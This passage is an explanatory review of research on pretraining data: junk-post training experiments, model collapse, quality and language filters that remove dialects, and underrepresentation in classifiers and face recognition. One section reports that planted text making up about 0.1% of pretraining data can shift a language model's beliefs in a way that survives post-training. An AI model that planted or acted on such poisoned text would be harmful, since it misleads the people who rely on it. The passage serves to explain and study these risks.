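The best-known results are for Llama3 8B under the engagement definition. As the junk share rose from 0% to 100%, its score on school science questions requiring step-by-step reasoning fell from 72.1 to 57.2. Its score on a test of finding the most common words in a long text fell from 83.7 to 52.3. The reasoning score had fallen only to 71.2 at 20% junk, and nearly half of its total drop came between 80% and 100%.

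The other models lost less on the reasoning test:

| Model | Before the extra training | Engagement: control | Engagement: all junk | Content: control | Content: all junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | about 88 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

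Under the content definition, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of junk, two of the four models hardly changed. Even Llama3 8B scored 77.6 with 80% junk, compared with 76.6 for the control with none, and its score fell only when all the data was junk.

Some of the loss came from the extra training itself. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama3 8B on the same amount of ordinary web text from C4, a cleaned corpus made from Common Crawl, its reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 66.6, about half of the 20-point drop seen after training on junk. The long-text results are stronger evidence that the posts themselves did harm. On 13 long-text tests, the original model scored 93.9, the one trained on C4 90.3 and the one trained on junk 71.0. Training on randomly chosen posts also lowered the score, to 76.4, so much of this damage seems to come from training on short posts of any kind.

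Safety got worse in the control groups too. Xing and colleagues measured how readily Llama3 8B followed harmful instructions, with higher scores meaning more risk. The original model scored 61.4. When junk was defined by engagement, the score rose to 68.0 after training on control posts and 88.8 after training on junk. When it was defined by content, the scores were 83.8 and 84.4, so junk was barely worse than the control posts. The findings on "dark traits", which attracted much of the attention, were also unreliable. Llama3 8B's psychopathy score on a personality test was 75.7 after junk and 39.7 after control posts, but Qwen2.5 7B scored about 1 or less after either.

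Junk training may have made Llama3 8B skip reasoning steps more than it removed knowledge. Most of the junk-trained model's wrong answers on the reasoning test included no reasoning. It scored 14.9 points below the control when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but only 4.6 points below on the same questions without that request. After several rounds of criticism from a stronger model, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model did, but criticising its own answers did not help.

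Later training repaired some of the damage. With 50,000 instruction examples instead of 5,000, the model's gap from the original shrank from about 23 points to 9 on long text, and from 20 to 17.3 on reasoning. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text helped less.

These results apply to a finished model that is then trained only on posts. The finished Olmo 3 mix is nearly five million times the size of the junk set, and a few million tokens of posts scattered through it would probably have no visible effect. The training settings also matter. When the researchers made each adjustment to the model a tenth as large, the gap between control and junk on the long-text tests shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

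No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the experiment's data and some of its tests, but it compares methods of picking good examples out of a pool that is 90% junk. The experiment is good evidence that training on short, popular posts can damage a small model, but weak evidence about the effect of junk in an ordinary web corpus.

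### Model collapse

When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare content can disappear over successive generations, an effect known as model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. Someone who rolls a fair die ten times has a 16% chance of never rolling a 2. If that happens and they reweight the die to match those ten rolls, the new die can never show a 2.

The same can happen to a rare subject. Suppose that 1 of 100 training texts describes an unusual symptom, and that a model learns this share perfectly. It then writes 100 new texts, which become the only training set for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the symptom is:

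0.99^100 = 0.37

Once the symptom is missing, no later model can recover it. If the process continues, the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A subject that fills 20 of the 100 texts is almost certain to survive the first step. The process therefore mainly removes uncommon illnesses, minority dialects and other content that was already scarce.

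Developers often set models to prefer likely wordings, which adds a second source of loss in real systems. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that with that setting, even a perfect model would produce too much of the most common content.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on encyclopedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

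*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) challenges the assumption that each generation of models discards the old data. In its experiments, models trained on human text plus all the machine text produced so far, and their errors did not keep growing. The rare symptom example shows why. If the original 100 texts stay in the training set and 100 machine-written ones join them, at least 1 text in 200 will mention the symptom. That share can shrink as more machine text arrives, but it cannot reach zero.

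Researchers still disagree about how much human text models need. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that models need more human data than earlier work implied. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating machine text can leave the final model worse than one trained on human text alone.

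Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Any loss of performance qualifies under some definitions, while others require errors to grow without limit. Under one, a model has collapsed if it stops benefiting from more data, even if it never loses anything it has learned.

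Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions of model collapse are avoidable but that the threat to rare content is real. Developers still have Common Crawl's releases from before 2022, and people continue to write new pages, so nobody has to train on machine text alone. But the old releases don't cover recent events. If few people write about a new local dispute or a newly discovered illness, machine-written pages could soon outnumber theirs.

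### Text planted to sway models

Most spammers want clicks or sales and affect models only incidentally. Other people publish text so that models will learn a particular claim. This planted text skews a model in one direction, as label errors do when they always favour the same group, and adding more of it makes the skew worse.

Xing and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yiming Zhang and others, which found that planted text making up 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to change models' beliefs and behaviour, and that the changes survived post-training. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's finished mix, 0.1% would be about 6 billion tokens, far more than most people could publish. But if the effect depends on a fixed number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus, a larger corpus offers little protection.

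False pages that are a tiny share of the whole corpus can also be a large share of the text on a narrow subject. Suppose 40 pages correctly describe how a herb interacts with a heart drug, and someone adds 60 pages that call the combination safe. The false pages make up 60% of the text on that question, but only about 0.000002% of the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix. The same 60 pages would hardly matter on a subject with a million accurate ones. A model is therefore most likely to learn medical falsehoods on subjects with few reliable pages, and paywalls and crawler blocks leave it with even fewer.

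Propaganda networks run the same stories on many sites, which gives them a larger scale. Removing duplicates limits the effect of exact copies, but translated and reworded versions can pass as separate sources. Careful news outlets add to the imbalance when they block crawlers.

When a chatbot repeats a story from one of these networks, it may have found the story through a web search while answering, not in its training data. To find out which, a tester can ask the same question with search turned off. If the false claim disappears, the developer needs to change which sources the search uses, since retraining the model would not help.

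## How filters choose which text counts as good

Before training, developers run web pages through a series of filters that remove most junk text. Nobody can read billions of pages, so each filter relies on something a computer can measure, such as how many lines end with a full stop or how closely the wording resembles Wikipedia. These filters remove a lot of spam, but they also remove poems, shop listings, dialect, and English pages with some Chinese on them.

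### From raw pages to a corpus

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl releases. They extracted the main text of each page and used a blocklist of web addresses to remove adult sites. They then used a small model to estimate the probability that each page was in English, and dropped pages that scored below 0.65. Rules on length, symbols and repetition removed more, leaving about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies within each release reduced that to 20 trillion, and a final set of rules reduced it to 15 trillion.

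To choose the final rules, the team trained small models on differently filtered text and compared their test scores. One rule from the older corpus C4 deletes every line that does not end with a punctuation mark. It raised scores more than any other C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of tokens. The team replaced it with a milder rule that removed 10% of tokens by dropping any page where 12% or fewer of the lines end with punctuation. Both rules catch menus and keyword lists well, but they can also remove poems and chat logs.

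Stricter filtering sometimes made the corpus worse. When the team removed near-copies across all 96 releases instead of within each one, the oldest releases lost up to 90% of their text. In one release from 2013, the surviving pages had more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the deleted ones. Good pages probably stay online for years, so later releases contain copies of them, while much spam disappears quickly and therefore looks unique.

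Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a Common Crawl sample survives some common filters:

| Filter | What it requires | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English only | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | At least two uses of words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
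| RefinedWeb | All of the above, plus similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules, removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

### What language filters and blocklists remove

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose writing filters remove. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' interests, locations and occupations from those pages, then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

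Language filters gave English pages from Asia the lowest scores, even after accounting for topic and length. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained names of local people, places and products that the filters misclassified as foreign text. A filter could therefore remove a Taipei restaurant's page from an English corpus because its menu is bilingual, but keep the page of a similar restaurant in London.

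Lucy and colleagues also found that filters favoured individuals over organisations, although they had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. A widely used set of rules from the language model Gopher removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product.

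A word blocklist removes any page that contains a listed term, whatever the page is about. C4's developers used one to exclude obscene and offensive text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined its effect on African American Language. Many Black Americans use this variety of English, which has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means he drives regularly.

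The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents in C4, reducing the total from 395 million to 365 million. It removed 37% of the documents that a classifier had flagged as African American Language, reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604. Some of this removal was intended, since raters found more offensive and stereotyped text in the version without the blocklist. However, the list missed swear words masked with asterisks.

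### How a quality classifier scores a page

Rules cannot recognise a clear explanation, so many developers add a quality classifier, as the Olmo 3 team did. They train it to tell chosen examples of good text from a sample of ordinary web text. If the samples are the same size and the classifier learns the difference perfectly, its score for a page is:

score = probability of the page among the good examples / (that probability + its probability in ordinary web text)

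A page that is four times as probable among the good examples as in ordinary web text scores 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The developer then keeps the highest-scoring pages, perhaps the top tenth.

A page can get a high score without being typical of the good examples, as long as it is even less typical of the web. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this by training models on increasingly strict selections. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions, but often made them worse at predicting the good examples themselves. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these classifiers help mainly by removing noisy text, and that they measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to general quality.

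The choice of examples therefore favours some subjects over others. Lucy and colleagues tested a classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its good examples. It placed 43% of game developers' pages in its top-scoring tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. If occupation made no difference, both figures would be about 10%. Across the quality classifiers they tested, pages by people in less prestigious jobs also tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak.

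### The school newspaper study

Research on whose writing these classifiers favour largely began with *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan, Card and colleagues. They rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from its published description. The filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They used the filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, and compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and education data.

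Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each of the following differences raised a school's expected score by about 1 percentage point, with the other factors held constant:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a degree
- local homes worth twice as much
- four times as many students

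These effects are modest, but they add up. Take one school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the typical home is worth $400,000. Compare it with a school of the same size and type in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The study's estimates imply a gap of about 11 points:

6.9 (urban location) + 2.4 (education) + 2.0 (home values) = 11.3

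All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so plenty of rural schools score well.

An article's topic had a larger effect. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. If a wealthy school's newspaper covers national politics, its scores may owe as much to that topic as to how well its pupils write.

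The filter did not measure accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between their scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, a large difference would have been obvious. So a filter like this one cannot make up for the reliable news that a corpus loses when sites block crawlers.

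The filter's scores also differed from other judgements of writing. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, the question an essay answered predicted its filter score much better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

The newspapers are not a random sample of American writing, because all of them used the same website template and schools that couldn't afford to run a website are missing. But every article came from a school newspaper, so the study could compare richer and poorer places within a single kind of writing.

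### How a language model's scores produced FineWeb-Edu

Some newer filters define good text using a language model's ratings. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. A page earned one point for some basic information on an educational topic and more for coherence, relevance to school subjects and a clear style. The instructions reserved the top mark for pages ideally suited to teaching young pupils.

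Llama 3 was too slow to rate the whole corpus, so the team trained a much smaller model to imitate it, using 410,000 of the ratings. On another 50,000 held back for testing, the smaller model scored 82% on F1, a measure that combines the share of educational pages it found with the share of its choices that were right. Running it on all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processing time on Nvidia H100 chips. The team kept pages that scored at least 3, which came to about 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus made from FineWeb, reports that a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

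The strict cut-off improved results on school-style tests. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU, the exam in academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Developers still use the corpus, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among the training data for a new model.

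The instructions specified primary and middle-school material because Llama 3 would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. Despite this focus, the resulting model predicted scientific papers better than the FineWeb model did, though it predicted informal text worse. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely tokens.

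| Text | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| A forum for "incels", an online subculture known for hostility to women | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

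Both kinds of tweet became much harder to predict after the educational filter was applied, so most of the change reflects a loss of informal writing in general. The African American-aligned tweets already had 2.5 times the perplexity of the white-aligned ones before the filter, and had 3.0 times afterwards.

Style can affect the score even when the information stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing their content. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas tested. About 6% of the documents that had scored 2 or less now passed the cut-off of 3. Some of the gain may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a disorganised page clearer.

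Part of the problem seems to come from the original ratings. When three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The usual gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting.

### African American Language in 12 corpora

Deas and colleagues looked for African American Language in 12 mostly English corpora. They used a classifier that estimates which demographic group's language a document most resembles, based on its wording. For the four largest corpora, they analysed samples of 250 gigabytes.

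| Corpus | Documents flagged as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of flagged documents was about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. Deas and colleagues treated FineWeb-Edu as a special case because it selects only educational material. It is hard to say what the right share would be in any of these corpora, since many Black Americans do not use African American Language, and those who do may write in mainstream English on a company website. But it is hard to believe that 9 documents in a million reflects how often people write in African American Language.

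The counts are uncertain. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4. They confirmed features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those it had given 90% or more. Many false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The confirmation rate is about 42% when weighted by the number of documents at each level of confidence. If that rate held for every flagged document, the dialect's true share of C4 would be about 0.03%, although the classifier must also have missed some examples.

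Even the genuine matches were often poor examples of how people speak. The raters thought 51% of the C4 texts with confirmed features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 may therefore learn the dialect partly from spam, advertising and songs.

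The three raters also considered 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and thought that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. These figures are weak evidence because the raters disagreed so much that three other people could easily have produced different percentages. Their chance-adjusted agreement was only 0.19 for inappropriateness, and for stereotyping it was −0.02, no better than chance.

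Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and mainstream English from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores. Surprisingly, two of the exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

The test used only documents with a classifier probability of at least 80%, a range in which the raters had confirmed less than a third of the C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 has a similar error rate, many of the documents the filters rejected may have been keyword spam. The perplexity results for tweets do not have this problem, because the tweets come from a collection made to study the dialect. Together, the two sets of results make it likely that filters remove the dialect, but they do not show how much.

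### How filtering shrinks a small group's share

Suppose that 1,000 pages in a collection of a million are in a minority dialect, and that a filter keeps 20% of them and 60% of all other pages. It keeps 200 dialect pages and 599,400 others, so the dialect's share falls from 0.1% to about 0.033%:

200 / (200 + 599,400) = 0.00033

As with crawler blocks, the change in the dialect's share depends on the ratio of the two survival rates, here 20/60, or one third. A pipeline has many filters, and their effects multiply. A second filter with the same survival rates would leave 40 dialect pages and reduce the share to 0.011%. Each filter's developer might consider its effect tolerable without measuring the combined result.

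Whether a developer should accept this loss depends partly on what else the filter removes along with the dialect. Training on text chosen by the educational filter also made the model worse at predicting text from a misogynist forum, which most developers would count as a benefit. Turning filters off would bring back spam as well as informal writing, and would lower models' test scores at the amounts of computing power developers now use.

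That last drawback may eventually disappear. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did best when trained on filtered text, but with enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, even though the tests measured how well they predicted clean text, including FineWeb-Edu. A large model can apparently learn from bad pages without imitating them when it reads or writes good ones.

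For the whole of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules at about 10^30 computing operations. This is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and is extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They also expect false statements in otherwise normal text to harm even large models, but filters that judge style would not remove those statements.

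Developers with less text have more reason to filter. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models did better when trained several times on a small, strictly filtered set than when trained once on a larger, more loosely filtered one. The result may not apply to dialects, because strict filters could leave too few dialect pages to repeat.

### Ways to keep more informal writing

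Mixing corpora that were filtered differently can recover some of what a single filter removes. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) combined FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, whose classifier learned from example chatbot conversations and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each corpus and on mixtures of the two.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
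|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in everyday situations) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |

The mixture kept most of the gains on school subjects and recovered much of the loss on everyday ones. None of the tests measured dialect, and text can be conversational without containing dialect. DCLM-Baseline had about 11 times FineWeb-Edu's share of documents flagged as African American Language, but only about a third of FineWeb's.

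A developer who wants to protect a dialect could use examples confirmed by native speakers to check how many pages in that dialect pass each filter, then loosen the filters that remove too many. This would help only with text the crawler had found. In tests on confirmed sources, 11 of the 16 filters favored transcripts of natural conversation over tweets and hip hop lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter, and recommend that developers involve speakers of African American Language in selecting the sources.

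## What a model does with groups and subjects it has seldom seen

Even a carefully filtered corpus may contain only a few hundred pages in a minority dialect or a few dozen about a rare illness. Classifiers have the same problem when their training records include few people from some group. Errors on a small group hardly raise the average loss, so training favours rules that suit the majority. A few examples can also be unusual by chance, which makes anything the model learns from them unreliable.

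### Why the majority's rule wins

Take a lender with records of 1,000 past borrowers, 950 from group A and 50 from group B. Its training program has to choose between two rules for predicting who will repay. The first rule gets 5% of group A and 40% of group B wrong. The second gets 10% of group A and 5% of group B wrong. Their average errors are:

first rule: (0.95 × 5%) + (0.05 × 40%) = 6.75%

second rule: (0.95 × 10%) + (0.05 × 5%) = 9.75%

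The program chooses the first rule, although the second would lower group B's error rate by 35 percentage points and raise group A's by only 5. The two rules tie when group B makes up 12.5% of the examples, so for the program to choose the second rule, the lender would need to raise B's share above that level or give each B example more weight. A more flexible model might avoid the compromise by fitting both groups well.

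### Why small samples mislead

The second effect would exist even if the lender built a separate model for each group. Suppose that half of the borrowers in each group repay. The proportion in a random sample will differ from one half by chance, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true proportion and n is the number of examples. When p is one half, the standard error is 0.071 for 50 examples and 0.016 for 950. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the lender's estimate for group B could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%, while its estimate for group A would probably be between 47% and 53%. If the lender divides group B by type of credit history and has ten people of each type, the standard error for each type rises to 0.16.

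These errors are random, so another sample might overrate group B where this one underrates it. But a lender usually trains on one sample and uses the model for years, so every applicant from group B gets the same mistaken estimate. Unlike the majority's advantage in the average loss, this problem shrinks as the dataset grows. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, group B would have 500 examples and a standard error of 0.022.

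Small samples also make unfairness hard to measure. If the test data include only 20 people from group B who would repay, and the system approves 80% of them, its actual approval rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. A large gap in true positive rates between groups could go unnoticed, or a fair system could appear to have one.

### Which errors more data can reduce

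Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error rate into three parts:

group error = noise + model bias + variance

| Part | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the recorded details | Recording more details about each person |
| Model bias | How far the typical prediction, across many possible training sets, is from the best possible one | A more flexible model |
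| Variance | How much predictions change from one training set to another | More examples |

Model bias is narrower than bias in general because it covers only what the type of model cannot fit. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts of the error. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even if the developer has unlimited examples of both.

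Chen and colleagues describe the effect of more data with a curve:

group error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of examples n grows, but δ remains however many examples the developer collects. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10, the error is 24% with 50 examples, 17% with 200 and 11% with 5,000, and it never falls below 10%.

One test used census records of 32,561 Americans and a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced that gap by 40%, but a curve fitted to the results implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

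Noise may explain part of the remaining gap between women and men. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations the gap was much smaller, with 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men missed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded details may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing "manager" into more specific jobs could help more than adding records of women with the same vague label.

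A group's size does not reliably predict its error rate either. In another test, Chen and colleagues used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the total, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. It was least accurate for patients in the "other" category, who made up 14.8%. Error rates also varied with the illness. Among cancer patients, they ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

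### When the majority's examples are enough

A small group can benefit from the majority's examples. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

Whether to combine the groups depends on how different they are. The earlier example had 950 borrowers from group A and 50 from group B. If half of each group repays, combining them reduces the standard error of the estimate for group B from 0.071 to 0.016. But if half of group A and 70% of group B repay, the combined estimate will be about 51%, which is 19 points too low for group B. In this example, combining the records improves the estimate for group B only if the true rates differ by less than about 7 points.

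Real models use many details at once, but the same principle applies. If missed payments predict default equally well in both groups, a model can learn this pattern from group A alone. But if people in group B often borrow informally, so that their credit files look empty, what the model learns about empty files from group A will be wrong for group B.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found that removing a disadvantaged group from the training set clearly widened the true positive rate gap in only two of eight comparisons. Shared patterns probably explain this surprising result.

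### *Gender Shades*

That result seems to conflict with the best-known evidence on underrepresentation. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and divided them by gender and skin tone. The error rates in 2017 were:

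| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

People often quote the study's highest error rate for darker-skinned women, 34.7%, alongside its highest for lighter-skinned men, 0.8%, but these figures come from different systems. The largest gap within one system was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy hid these differences, since even IBM's system was right 87.9% of the time.

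Differences between the parliaments' photographs did not fully explain the gaps. When Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses, error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%.

However, the study did not test whether underrepresentation caused the errors, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. The results for Face++ suggest that a shortage of dark-skinned faces is not the whole explanation. Its system made almost no errors on darker-skinned men but misclassified a third of darker-skinned women, so it must have been biased toward classifying dark-skinned people as male. That could happen if its training photographs included few dark-skinned women, or if it relied on signs of gender, such as hairstyles, that differ between populations. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest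 that skin tone may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

The results of *Gender Shades* and the removal experiments are compatible if the groups shared a pattern in most of Ceccon and colleagues' datasets but not in the photographs. For example, a model can learn how education relates to employment from one ethnic group and apply it to another, but it may not be able to learn what a Senegalese woman looks like from photographs of Finns.

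### Experiments with the mix of faces

Researchers have since changed the mix of faces in training sets. Most of these experiments test face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Their results do not support a simple rule that equal numbers of faces from each group produce equal accuracy.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained models on 89 mixes of faces labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian in a public dataset. Each mix had 5,000 people, with 18 photographs of each person. Accuracy was more even across the groups with a mix of 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group than with 25% from each, while average accuracy stayed at 75%. The most even results came from a mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces, with no Caucasian or Indian faces.

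Equal accuracy across groups is not necessarily high accuracy, since a model can achieve it by getting worse at the group it handles best. The training sets were also tiny by commercial standards. Still, other experiments also suggest that a group's share of the training data does not alone determine how accurate a model is for that group. When *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) removed every White person from a training set, accuracy remained higher on White faces than on Black or East Asian ones, though the White test photographs may have been easier to match. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) reports that a model whose developers had not tried to balance its training data was at least as accurate for African-American faces as for Caucasian ones.

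The choice of faces to keep in a training set may matter as much as the number kept. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), researchers removed half the people of one ethnicity from the training set. Some of the resulting models did better on certain ethnicities than a model trained on everyone.

Underrepresentation did matter in a more recent test of face detection, the simpler task of finding the faces in a picture. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the apparent ethnicity and sex of faces in 16,256 images, about 71% of which were labelled White. They then trained a detector several times, leaving out a different ethnic group each time. Removing Black faces increased the differences between groups more than removing Asian, Indian or White faces did, perhaps because the detector could learn less about Black faces from the other groups. One person assigned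 all the labels, so the finding would be more secure if a repeat with several annotators confirmed it.

### Face analysis since 2018

Face recognition has become much more accurate since *Gender Shades*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. In good conditions, such as passport checks, the best systems make about one error in 1,000 attempts. But differences between groups remain, and accuracy is much lower on surveillance images.

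The most persistent differences between groups in face recognition are in false positives, where the system matches photographs of two different people. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a fixed cutoff. If pairs of strangers from one group tend to get higher scores than pairs from another, the same cutoff produces more false matches in the first group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names underrepresentation in the training data as one possible cause. It attributes many false negatives, where the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin, which more training data would not fix.

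Small false positive rates can matter a great deal in a large search. If photographs of strangers in group A match once in 100,000 comparisons, comparing one person's photograph with those of 10,000 others from the same group will produce 0.1 false matches on average. If the rate in group B is 100 times as high, the same search will produce ten. This arithmetic applies to systems that compare the photograph with every stored face separately, which not all systems do.

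By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, mostly of Black people. The Federation of American Scientists blames careless use as well as the software. In one case, police arrested someone with no evidence beyond a grainy image of a man in a hood.

Average errors and differences between groups are also falling in the newest age estimation software that NIST tests, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026). These results don't show how well a current system would classify gender, because that is a different task from recognition or age estimation.

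### Rare facts in language models

A language model can apply what it has learned about grammar or arithmetic to an unfamiliar subject, but it must learn many facts individually. For example, knowing where a thousand famous poets were born does not reveal the birthplace of an obscure one, so the model needs text about that particular poet.

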